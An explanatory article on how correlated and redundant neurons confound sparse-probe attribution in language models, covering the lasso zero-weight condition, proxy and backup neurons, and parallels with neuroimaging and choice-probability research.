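# Correlated neurons and zero weights: how redundancy confounds neuron-level attribution in neural networks

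## Neurons, sparse probes and what a zero weight means

Neuron-level attribution is the part of AI interpretability research that tries to identify which individual units, or neurons, in a neural network are responsible for a behaviour. A large language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text, contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Researchers want to know whether a small number of them make it write French, refuse a request or state a falsehood. In one common method, the researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the value of every neuron, and fits a simple statistical model that predicts the behaviour from those values using as few neurons as possible. The researcher then attributes the behaviour to the neurons that remain in the fitted model.

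When two neurons carry the same signal, so that their activations rise and fall together, the statistical model can use just one and give the other a weight of exactly zero, even though the network may rely on that other neuron. This is an example of redundancy, which means that several neurons provide the same information about a behaviour or have the same effect on it.

### What a neuron reads and writes

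Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Its layers update this vector in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector the residual stream, and later work on neurons has largely adopted the paper's description of it. The stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries and writes to it by adding its own result.

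Attention layers move information from one token to another. Feed-forward layers, or MLP layers, work on each token separately. A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one coordinate of the hidden layer inside a feed-forward block, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. In its plainest form it works like this:

- It compares the stream, after a rescaling step, with its own input weight vector. The result is large when the stream points in roughly the direction of that vector.
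- It passes the result through a nonlinear function that lets large positive values through and flattens strongly negative ones to about zero. What comes out is the activation.
- It multiplies its output weight vector by the activation and adds the product to the stream.

The neuron's activation is *a* = σ(*w*_in · *x* + *b*), where *x* is the rescaled stream, *b* is a constant and σ is the nonlinear function. The neuron writes *a* · *w*_out.

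Many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes such a neuron as having two reading weight vectors and one output weight vector. Its activation is Swish(*w*_gate · *x*) × (*w*_in · *x*), where Swish is a flattening function. The same neuron can write in two opposite directions depending on context. Suppose the gate vector detects that a verb should come next, and the input and output vectors both represent the word *review*. When a verb should come next and the stream already points towards *review*, the neuron pushes it further in that direction. When the stream points away from *review*, the activation is negative and the neuron subtracts the output vector instead.

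Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, point out that one research tradition uses "neuron" for any coordinate of any hidden vector, including the residual stream, while another uses it only for the hidden units of feed-forward layers. The argument for the narrower use is that the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes a single unit more likely to mean something on its own. The residual stream lacks this property. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior.

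### A probe's weights and the network's weights

A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the network, that a researcher trains on the network's activations to predict a label. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) defines a separate task and dataset for the probe and the original model. For example, the original model might judge whether a text is favourable, while the probe uses the model's activations to predict which words are nouns. The original model learns its task first and then only supplies activations to the probe.

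A linear probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. With thousands of neurons and far fewer labelled examples, the probe would fit noise, so researchers add a penalty on the weights, usually L2 or L1. An L2 penalty is based on the sum of the squared weights. A weight of 0.01 adds almost nothing to that sum, so shrinking it to zero brings little benefit. An L1 penalty is based on the sum of the absolute weights, so shrinking a weight from 0.01 to zero reduces the penalty as much as shrinking it from 1.00 to 0.99, and a weight that improves the fit too little goes to exactly zero. A sparse probe is a probe with an L1 penalty strong enough to set most weights to zero. Its selected neurons are those with non-zero weights, and the rest are zero-weight neurons.

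The penalties also treat correlated neurons differently. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation across inputs. It is 1 when the relation is exact and both rise together, −1 when it is exact and one falls as the other rises, and 0 when there is no such relation. According to the introduction to glmnet, a software package for fitting penalised models, L2 pulls the weights of correlated predictors towards each other, while L1 tends to pick one and discard the others.

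The probe's weights are easy to confuse with the network's. The network's weights (the input, gate and output vectors above) come from training on text and take part in every computation the network performs. The researcher fits the probe's weights later, and deleting them would not change how the network runs. A zero probe weight means only that, on this dataset, for this label and at this penalty strength, giving the neuron a small weight would not improve the prediction enough to offset the penalty, given the neurons the probe already uses. The neuron's output vector may still be large, and later layers may depend on the neuron's output.

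Non-zero weights also need careful interpretation, because a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it. Belinkov reports an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the network had no use for the property in its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

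### Two neurons and three networks

In a toy case, two neurons, A and B, are almost always equal. In the binary version, both are 1 on every recorded input that has some feature, such as being in French, and 0 on every other recorded input. The network outputs 1 when it shows the behaviour of interest and 0 otherwise. Three different networks fit this description.

| Network | Rule | A=0, B=0 | A=1, B=1 | A=1, B=0 | A=0, B=1 |
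|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | output = A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared | output = (A+B)/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Backup | output = min(1, A+B) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the proxy network, A is a causal neuron, meaning that the network produces the behaviour through it and changing it can change the behaviour. B is a proxy neuron, which tracks A but has no effect of its own. In the shared network, each neuron supplies half the output. In the backup network, either neuron can sustain the behaviour if the other is removed, so each is the other's backup neuron.

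The recordings contain only the first two columns of values. Whichever network produced them, A, B and the output are either all 0 or all 1 in each row. The three datasets are identical row by row, so any calculation that takes only these rows as input, including correlations, significance tests and every kind of probe, must return the same answer for all three networks. Ten million more rows of the same sort would not change this. Telling the networks apart requires a row in which A and B differ. If A is 1 and B is 0, the shared network can be identified, but the other two both output 1. Only a row with A at 0 and B at 1 gives a different output for each network.

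A sparse probe fitted to these recordings might keep A and give B a weight of zero. If the proxy network produced the data, the probe happens to have picked the right neuron. But a fourth network, with the rule output = B, would have produced the same rows, and the probe would then have given zero weight to the only neuron that affects the output. In the shared network, the zero-weight neuron contributes half of the output, and in the backup network it could produce all of it. A neuron with no connection to the behaviour would also get a weight of zero.

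Real neurons are rarely exact copies, so the example also has a noisy version. In this version, A and B are standardised (mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across inputs) and correlate at 0.99. Each then accounts for about 98% of the other's variance, and their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The outputs A and (A+B)/2 differ by about 0.07 on a typical input, a gap that someone with an exact, noise-free record of the output could find. Researchers who study behaviours usually have only a yes-or-no label for each response, such as "correct" or "incorrect", and some of these labels are wrong. A gap of 0.07 would change few of them.

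### Detection, causal effect and unique localization

The statement that a few neurons are "responsible for" a behaviour can mean three different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

Of the three claims a study can make about a set of neurons, the weakest is detection, which means that the neurons predict the behaviour. The evidence is a probe's performance on inputs it did not see in training. Researchers often report this as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Causal effect is the claim that changing the neurons changes the behaviour. Supporting it requires an intervention such as ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with zero or an average value. Unique localization is the claim that no other set of neurons would do as well. Testing only the chosen set cannot settle this, because the claim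 is also about every other set. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* that researchers should test these claims separately, since the first two can hold while the third fails.

Neurons A and B show that detection, causal effect and uniqueness are separate claims. Detection holds for both neurons in all three networks. A also has a causal effect in all three, but ablating it in the backup network would not reveal this. When B is at 1, setting A to zero leaves the output at 1, so A's influence appears only if one switches it on while B is off. Uniqueness can refer to either causing the output or predicting it. In the proxy network, A is the only cause of the output but not the only good predictor, because B predicts it equally well. Finding a second set of neurons that predicts the behaviour therefore shows that the first set was not the only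 good detector. The first set could still be the only cause, but its predictive success is no longer a reason to believe so.

### How sparse probing came to language models

The use of an L1 penalty to find single meaningful units is older than the transformer-based language models it is now applied to. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to read text one character at a time, updating an internal memory as it went, on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained L1-penalised classifiers on its 4,096 memory units. Among the units that contributed, they found one that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A simple threshold on this "sentiment unit" classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while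 the network generated text, the reviews were mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable, respectively.

That is good evidence that the unit detects sentiment, and the generated reviews are decent evidence that it affects the model's output. Radford and colleagues went further and suggested that this unit holds nearly everything the model retains about sentiment. The two accuracies instead support the conclusion that the unit is enough on its own. Comparing it with all 4,096 units doesn't show how well the other 4,095 would have done without it.

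In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) made this kind of discovery systematic by searching the feed-forward neurons of transformers. They probed for more than 100 features, including the language of a text, parts of speech and people's occupations, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used *k*-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use at most *k* neurons. Choosing the *k* neurons is hard because the number of possible subsets grows rapidly with *k*. Earlier work had ranked neurons one at a time, by the difference in average activation between the two classes, by mutual information with the label, or by the size of their weights in an L1-penalised probe. Gurnee and colleagues added two methods. One starts from a large set, keeps only the neurons with the largest weights, refits and repeats. The other, feasible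 only for small *k*, finds a subset that is provably the best predictor on the data. Even this proof doesn't resolve redundancy, since the single-neuron probes for neurons A and B in the binary version are both optimal.

In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that each respond to many unrelated phrases and identify one of them only in combination. The sum of three such neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations they examined. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to represent one thing, such as French text, and ablations supported this reading. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, fixing one French neuron at zero raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on French text by 8% on average and barely changed it on other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about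 524,000 neurons, the rise was 0.2%. The larger model may have many other neurons that carry the same signal, or it may gain less from this one. Ablating a single neuron cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Gurnee and colleagues wrote that probing "offers limited insight into causation" and is highly sensitive to accidental features of the dataset. They also warned that a search for the sparsest classifier may miss important neurons that are redundant within the probing data, and that finding them all takes repeated rounds of pruning.

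Sparse probing has remained in use, while that warning has had less influence. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists sparse probes among the existing ways of explaining feed-forward neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald use an L1-penalised probe to select coordinates in BERT, an older language model, and a separate L2-penalised probe to evaluate them. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) may make the boldest use of the method so far. In *H-Neurons*, they identify "hallucination-associated" neurons, fewer than one in a thousand, by their non-zero weights in a sparse probe, and treat each weight as a direct measure of the neuron's role in hallucination.

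## Why a sparse fit drops an informative neuron

Under an L1 penalty, whether a neuron's weight is zero depends on how strongly the neuron correlates with the part of the label that the rest of the probe leaves unexplained. The same neuron can therefore get a large weight alongside some neurons and none alongside others. This affects whether a probe weight can measure a neuron's role, as Gao and colleagues assume.

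### The condition for a zero weight

The simplest sparse fit is the lasso, which is least-squares regression with an L1 penalty. Suppose that the label *y* and every neuron's activation *x*ⱼ are standardised. The fit's output on an input is *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, and the residual *y* − *z* is what the output fails to explain. The lasso chooses the weights that minimise

average of ½(*y* − *z*)² + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …),

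where λ is the strength of the penalty.

Take a neuron whose weight is zero and change the weight to a tiny number ε. The squared-error term falls by ε times the covariance between the neuron and the residual. (There is also a term in ε², which is negligible when ε is small.) The penalty rises by λ|ε|. The change therefore pays only if the covariance is larger than λ in absolute value. Since the whole expression is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, a weight that no small change can improve is also the best one overall. This gives two conditions:

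- If *w*ⱼ = 0, the covariance of *x*ⱼ with the residual lies between −λ and λ.
- If *w*ⱼ is not zero, that covariance is exactly λ or −λ, with the same sign as *w*ⱼ.

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) calls the features that reach λ the equicorrelation set because, on standardised data, they all have the same correlation with the residual and no other feature has a higher one. Strictly, λ limits the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the residual's standard deviation. The paper sums the squared errors instead of averaging them, so its λ is larger by a factor equal to the number of examples.

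When the fit is empty, the residual is the label itself, so a neuron can enter if its correlation with the label is above λ. Once the fit includes other neurons, entry depends directly on the neuron's correlation with the residual they leave, rather than with the label.

Probes for yes-or-no labels usually use logistic loss. The probe turns *z* into a probability *p*, and the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Changing a weight by ε changes the average loss by −ε times the average of *x*ⱼ(*y* − *p*), with *y* coded as 0 or 1. The condition for a zero weight is the same as before, except that the residual is the label minus the predicted probability. *SIGLE* (2022), a procedure for statistical inference after a fit of this kind, uses these conditions to find which labels would have led to a given selection. The weights no longer have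 a simple formula, but arguments that rely only on the condition hold for both losses.

The number of examples also limits how many neurons can receive a non-zero weight. Tibshirani shows that a lasso fit with a unique solution has at most as many non-zero weights as there are examples, and the argument carries over to logistic loss. Cavus and colleagues gave their probe 348,160 neurons. For each dataset, they had 2,000 questions with ten responses each, before discarding questions with mixed results. Even if all 20,000 responses had counted as separate examples, at least 94% of the neurons would have received a weight of zero, regardless of what the language model was doing.

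### Two neurons at a correlation of 0.99

In the noisy version of the two-neuron example, A and B correlate at 0.99. Suppose A's correlation with the label is 0.80 and λ is 0.3. If only A has a weight, its covariance with the residual is 0.80 − *w*_A. This must equal λ, so *w*_A is 0.50. B's covariance with the residual is its label correlation minus 0.495 (0.99 × 0.50). B's weight stays at zero if this covariance is at most λ, which means B's label correlation is at most 0.795.

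The same calculation with only B in the fit shows that A's weight stays at zero once B's label correlation is above about 0.805. Between the two limits, both neurons have nonzero weights, and when B's label correlation is exactly 0.80, each weight is 0.25.

| Penalty | B's label correlation | Weight of A | Weight of B | A's covariance with output | B's covariance with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
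| L1, 0.3 | 0.792 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| L1, 0.3 | 0.800 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| L1, 0.3 | 0.810 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| L2, 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| L2, 0.1 | 0.810 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.766 | 0.767 |

Raising one correlation by 0.018 moves all the L1 weight from A to B. An L2 penalty (here 0.1 times half the sum of squared weights) also gives more weight to whichever neuron correlates more with the label, but it never brings the other's weight close to zero. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, accordingly describe L1 as suited to finding a few specialised neurons and L2 to finding groups that encode a concept jointly. The elastic net, which adds the two penalties, and penalties on whole groups of neurons are meant to do both. Cavus and colleagues found that L1 and L2 probes pick out largely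 different neurons in real models.

The instability also occurs without the L1 penalty. Unpenalized least squares gives A and B weights of 0.80 and 0 when B's correlation with the label is 0.792, and −0.10 and 0.90 when it is 0.81. These weights change more than they do with the penalty, and A's becomes negative even though A is positively correlated with the label. Because the two neurons are so similar, the data constrain the sum of their weights much more tightly than the difference.

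B also comes close to being selected. It equals 0.99 times A plus a small component that is unrelated to A and has a standard deviation of 0.14. When A is selected, its covariance with the residual is exactly λ, so the part B shares with A gives B a covariance of 0.99λ. B's unrelated component would need to contribute only the remaining 0.01λ for B to reach the threshold. A neuron with no connection to the behaviour would have a covariance near zero, yet it gets the same weight of 0. This part of the argument uses only the zero-weight condition, so it also holds for logistic probes.

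### How often the wrong neuron wins

The value 0.792 is what we would expect if B were a proxy for A and the label depended only on A plus unrelated noise, since 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. With unlimited data, the lasso would then correctly keep A and give B a weight of zero.

Correlations in a finite sample vary around their true values. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the difference between the two label correlations has a standard error of about 0.086 divided by the square root of the number of examples. A's true correlation with the label is 0.008 higher than B's, but the probe drops A when B's sample correlation is at least about 0.005 higher than A's. With 100 examples, this happens about 6% of the time, and the probe then gives zero weight to A, the only neuron that affects the behaviour. With 1,000 examples, it almost never happens.

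So a moderate amount of data is enough when there is a single proxy with a correlation of 0.99, but closer copies need more. At a correlation of 0.999, it takes 1,000 examples to get the error rate down to the same 6%. When a neuron has many near-copies, the fit is also more likely to select one of them instead because of sampling noise.

The lasso does worse on the shared network, in which A and B contribute equally. It should keep both neurons, but it does so only if their measured correlations with the label are within about 0.005 of each other. By the same calculation, it drops one of them in about 55% of samples of 100 and about 6% of samples of 1,000.

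More data does not help if B's true correlation with the label is higher than A's. This can happen when the labels contain a systematic error. The automatic judge that Cavus and colleagues used counts any response with an explicit refusal as incorrect. Suppose A makes the model state falsehoods, and B follows A but also responds a little to refusals. B could then have a true label correlation of 0.81, and a larger dataset would only make the fit more likely to select B.

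If A and B are exact copies, weights of 0.5 and 0, 0 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 0.3 give the same output and the same lasso penalty, so the result depends on the software. Tibshirani gives an example with five observations and ten variables in which two algorithms minimise the same lasso criterion, but one gives the fourth variable a weight of 0.497 and the other gives it zero. He also proves that the solution is unique with probability one if the features come from a continuous distribution. Real activations are close enough to continuous that this will usually apply.

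That result means that one dataset and one penalty have one best set of weights, so two correct programs will return the same weights. Other sets of neurons may still predict nearly as well, and unique localization requires that none do. The result also makes somewhat more precise the remark by Cavus and colleagues that an L1 penalty tends to pick "arbitrary cluster representatives". The choice is arbitrary among exact copies. The data determine the choice among near-copies, but by a margin so small that it may reflect nothing about the network.

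### Zero-weight neurons still track the probe's output

The last two columns of the table give each neuron's covariance with the probe's output. For a linear probe this is easy to compute. If Σ is the table of covariances between all the neurons, the covariance of neuron *j* with the output *z* is the *j*-th entry of Σ*w*:

cov(*x*ⱼ, *z*) = Σⱼ₁*w*₁ + Σⱼ₂*w*₂ + …

When a neuron has zero weight, its own term in this sum is zero, but every selected neuron it correlates with still contributes a nonzero term. In the first row of the table, B has zero weight, yet its covariance with the output is 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495, compared with 0.500 for A. B's correlation with the probe's output is 0.99, so a plot of one against the other would be almost a straight line.

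Brain researchers have long known about this problem. They train classifiers on recordings from many electrodes or small volumes of brain tissue and are tempted to read the weights as a map of brain function. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that such a map could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong places and miss the right ones. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the recordings, from a pattern, the strength with which that signal appears in each channel. They prove that each linear filter has exactly one corresponding pattern, provided that the part of the recordings that the pattern doesn't explain is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. For a single output, the pattern is proportional to Σ*w*.

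They tested this on simulated recordings from 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal of interest appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners. Across 100 simulated datasets, they compared the weights of three logistic classifiers with the true map of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. All three classifiers also put large weights on the upper-right corner, where there was no signal, and these weights were consistent enough that they would have passed a significance test.

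A penalty makes the weights a better guide to which neurons carry the signal, but still not a good one. Haufe and colleagues point out that a sparse filter may extract a signal that is present in many channels, and that a filter with many non-zero weights may extract a signal present in only one. So to find out whether few neurons carry the signal, we need to look at the pattern rather than at how many neurons the filter selects.

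For unpenalised least squares, the pattern Σ*w* is just each neuron's covariance with the label, which a researcher could compute without fitting anything. With a penalty, the two differ somewhat. If the probe's output contains a lot of unrelated material, neurons that carry that material will also show up in the pattern. The pattern's main limitation is that it cannot identify causes, since B's entry would be 0.495 in the proxy, shared and backup networks if their recordings matched. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about brain processes that rise and fall together, which none of these maps can separate.

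Some direct evidence suggests that neurons outside a sparse selection carry the signal in language models. Fan and colleagues ranked neurons in BERT by several methods and trained a new classifier on the top-ranked ones to recognise parts of speech. Average accuracy was 0.93 with 30 neurons from an L1 probe, 0.81 with 30 random neurons and 0.92 with 100 random neurons. Fan and colleagues take the random result mainly as a sign that the classifier can memorise the task. Widespread redundancy would produce the same numbers, and we can't tell from the comparison how much memorisation and redundancy each contribute.

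### Neurons with no read-out weight that predict choices

In Haufe's setting, the weights are those of the analyst's classifier. Neuroscientists have also studied the weights the brain itself uses, and the same expression appears in that case.

In a typical experiment, an animal makes one of two judgements about a stimulus while researchers record from a sensory neuron. The animal's choices vary even when the stimulus stays the same. The neuron's choice probability is the probability that it responds more strongly on a random trial with one choice than on a random trial with the other. This is the AUROC with the animal's choice as the label. Many researchers had taken a value above 0.5 as a sign that the animal was using the neuron.

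In the standard model, the brain adds up the neurons' responses with read-out weights *w* and chooses according to whether the total is above a threshold. Haefner, Gerwinn, Macke and Bethge worked out what choice probabilities this model implies in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability* (2013). Haefner (2015), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities*, gives an approximate formula that also covers uneven choices. When the two choices are equally common, it reduces to

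choice probability ≈ 0.5 + 0.45 × (*Cw*)ⱼ / √(*C*ⱼⱼ · *w*ᵀ*Cw*),

where *C* holds the covariances between the neurons' responses to a fixed stimulus. The fraction is the correlation between neuron *j* and the brain's weighted total. Its numerator is the expression Σ*w* again, so a neuron with a read-out weight of zero will still predict the choice if it correlates with neurons that the brain does read.

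Haefner works through a case in which the brain averages one large pool of neurons and ignores the rest. Suppose that neurons in the pool correlate with each other at 0.16 on average, and that neurons outside correlate with those inside at 0.08. The formula gives choice probabilities of about 0.68 inside the pool and 0.59 outside. In a pool this large, a neuron's choice probability depends almost entirely on its correlations with the pooled neurons rather than on its own weight. If the neurons outside correlated with the pool as strongly as its own members do, they would predict the choice equally well.

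The weights here correspond to the network's own weights in a language model, so these neurons are proxy neurons. Because correlations affect choice probabilities, researchers disagreed about whether choice probabilities reveal anything about how the brain reads its neurons. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* reports that some suspected correlated noise accounted for most of the effect. The 2013 analysis could resolve this in principle, since the choice probabilities and the correlations can both be measured and the equation solved for the weights. For near-copies, however, this is the same calculation as the unpenalised least-squares fit above, in which a shift of 0.018 moved B's weight from 0 to 0.90. The model also leaves out feedback, as *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* notes,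 so a neuron that only receives a signal about the decision could appear to have contributed to it. Later work, including *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, combines the correlations with the effects of switching off populations of neurons.

### Selected neurons with no signal of their own

The reverse error is also possible. A neuron uncorrelated with the label can get a non-zero weight because it helps the probe cancel noise in another neuron. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

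In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel records the signal plus an unrelated disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. In another example, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the other has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the nearly uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

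Something similar could easily happen in a language model. One neuron might respond to both false answers and long answers, and another only to long answers. A probe for falsehood could give the length neuron a negative weight to cancel the effect of length on the first neuron. The length neuron would then be selected, and a researcher who assumed that each weight shows a neuron's role would call it a falsehood neuron with a negative effect.

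An L1 penalty removes some suppressors, but only if it is strong enough. Suppose that the signal and the disturbance vary equally and the label is the signal itself. The mixed neuron then has a correlation of 0.71 with the label and the same correlation with the suppressor. The suppressor gets a weight whenever λ is below about 0.29, by the zero-weight condition. At λ = 0.2, the mixed neuron's weight is 0.73 and the suppressor's is −0.32. A researcher who relaxes the penalty to improve accuracy may therefore be adding suppressors. Comparing each selected neuron's weight with its plain correlation with the label is enough to find the clearest cases. The pattern Σ*w* is slightly less reliable because the penalty leaves some of the disturbance in the probe's output. In this example, the suppressor's entry in the pattern is 0.2, but the true value is zero.

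### When the lasso finds the right variables

The lasso does sometimes select the right features, and Zhao and Yu (2006) worked out when in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. They assume that the label is a weighted sum of a few features plus noise, and ask whether, as the amount of data grows, the lasso will give non-zero weights with the right signs to exactly those features.

The answer turns on what they call the irrepresentable condition. Take a feature that is not in the true model and use least squares to predict it from the features that are. Multiply each coefficient by the sign (+1 or −1) of that feature's true weight, and add up the results. For every irrelevant feature, the total must be below 1 in absolute value. In symbols,

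|*C*₂₁ *C*₁₁⁻¹ sign(*β*₁)| < 1,

where *C*₁₁ holds the covariances among the true features, *C*₂₁ those between the irrelevant and the true features, and *β*₁ the true weights. If the total stays below 1 by some fixed margin, a suitable choice of λ makes the probability of a correct selection approach 1. If the condition keeps failing as the data grow, no choice of λ will do this. The number of irrelevant features matters much less. Under further assumptions, which include normally distributed noise, it can grow almost exponentially with the number of examples.

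The proxy network passes because predicting B from A gives a coefficient of 0.99, just below 1. This is why enough data led to the right answer above.

Adding one more neuron can make the condition fail at much lower correlations. Let D and E be two unrelated causal neurons, each with a label correlation of 0.50, and let P be a proxy that correlates with each of them at 0.60. Regressing P on D and E gives coefficients that add up to 1.20. If the lasso selected only D and E, each would have a covariance of λ with the residual, and P would have a covariance of 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. A neuron with zero weight can have a covariance of at most λ, so P must enter at every penalty that lets D and E in.

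Stronger penalties make the result worse. P has a correlation of 0.60 with the label, so it is the first neuron to enter. At λ = 0.4, the fit selects only P, with a weight of 0.20, and gives both causal neurons, D and E, zero weight. At λ = 0.3, the weights are 0.21 for P and 0.07 each for D and E. These results assume unlimited data and exact knowledge of every correlation. No two neurons in this example correlate above 0.60, so a check for near-copies would not detect the problem.

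In practice, nobody can check the condition for a language model, because that requires knowing which neurons are in the true model. One can only check whether it would hold for every plausible set of neurons, which Zhao and Yu note is demanding once the sets are even moderately large. The assumption of a true linear model is also doubtful. A label such as "incorrect answer" comes from a long nonlinear computation followed by a judge's decision, and in the backup network even the two-neuron rule is not a weighted sum. Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees that the fit selects the variables in a formula for the label, but it doesn't establish that those variables are causes in the network.

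### How the scale of a neuron changes the choice

The calculations so far used standardised activations. On raw activations, a neuron with a larger scale incurs a smaller penalty, because it can produce the same change in the output with a smaller weight.

A small advantage can be enough. In the proxy network, the label correlations are 0.80 for A and 0.792 for B. If B's standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the lasso gives B a weight of 0.47 and A a weight of zero. B's coefficient on A rises from 0.99 to about 1.09, so the irrepresentable condition no longer holds, and a larger dataset would give the same wrong answer.

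The raw scale of a transformer neuron's activation is partly meaningless. If we double a gated neuron's input vector *w*_in and halve its output vector *w*_out, its activation doubles, but what it writes and the model's behaviour stay the same. A sparse probe on raw activations could still select a different neuron after this change.

One remedy is to use a measure that stays the same when one vector is doubled and the other halved. Cavus and colleagues, following Gao and colleagues, use one called CETT, which is the size of the neuron's contribution to its layer's output divided by the size of the whole output. But CETT still has a scale, and it favours neurons whose share of the output varies a lot.

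Cavus and colleagues use the liblinear solver with its penalty parameter *C* set to 1.0. At this setting, a neuron gets a non-zero weight only if its values multiplied by the residuals, summed over all examples, reach 1 in absolute value. Suppose such a probe receives raw CETT scores for 1,000 examples, half of them positive. A neuron's score then needs a standard deviation of at least 0.002 to enter a probe whose weights are all zero, even if it predicts the label perfectly. Each layer of the model has 10,240 neurons sharing one output, so many of their scores could fall below that threshold.

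Standardising every neuron removes the advantage of scale, but it is also a judgement about how to compare neurons. It stretches a neuron that is almost always silent and occasionally has a tiny activation to the same standard deviation as one that writes a large vector on every token. Neither standardising nor keeping the original scales is wrong for prediction, but they select different neurons from the same network.

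## Why neurons in a network carry the same signal

A sparse probe can give an informative neuron zero weight because other neurons already supply most of the same information. How often this happens depends on how strongly neurons in real networks correlate. Some of this correlation comes from the network's architecture, training and inputs, and the rest comes from how researchers combine examples or score neurons.

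### Correlated activity, shared information and equal effects

Two neurons can be redundant because their activations correlate, because they carry the same information about a label, or because they have the same effect on the output. Any of these can hold without the others. In the proxy network, A and B correlate almost perfectly and predict the output equally well, but only A affects it. Two neurons can also predict a label equally well while correlating only weakly, if each adds a lot of independent noise to the signal.

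In an early study, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) measured redundancy in BERT and XLNet, two older language models. By "neuron" they meant a coordinate of a layer's output vector, not a unit inside a feed-forward block, and each model has 9,984 of these coordinates. They grouped coordinates whose activations correlated, positively or negatively, and kept one at random from each group. Then they trained new classifiers on the remaining coordinates for eleven language tasks.

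Dalvi and colleagues found that they could remove 85% of BERT's coordinates with almost no loss of accuracy (88.2% on average, against 88.3% with all of them). But the setting that produced this result allowed groups whose average correlation could be as low as about 0.3. At that level, one coordinate accounts for only about 9% of another's variance, so the two are not near-copies. At a stricter setting, which required a correlation of about 0.7, they could discard about half. The looser setting preserved accuracy because many weakly correlated coordinates carry information about the same labels.

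Discarding a coordinate in this experiment only removed it from the new classifier's input, and the language model still used all of them. Deleting neurons from the model itself harms its performance much more. Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, deleted half of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without retraining it. Even in their best run, which protected the neurons with the largest estimated effect on the loss, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 6.2 to 42.6.

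Correlated neurons don't necessarily share information about a particular label. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped neurons in image classifiers by their connecting weights or by the correlations between their activations, then compared each group with random sets of the same size from the same layer. Neurons in a group shared visual features more than neurons in the random sets did, but they were not reliably more alike in the image classes they responded to.

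### Neurons that read the same direction

A feed-forward neuron responds to the residual stream along its input vector, so two neurons with similar input vectors read similar values. If Σ is the table of covariances between the entries of the rescaled stream, the values that neurons 1 and 2 read have a correlation of

*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ · *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂).

If the stream varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two neurons' pre-activations would equal the cosine of the angle between their input vectors. When one direction varies much more than the rest, neurons can correlate even though their input vectors are nearly perpendicular. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of any other, and two input vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.1 along it, with their remaining components perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the vectors is 0.01, but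 the pre-activations correlate at 0.50. The nonlinear function will usually weaken this correlation without removing it. Comparing the neurons' weights would not reveal that this pair is redundant.

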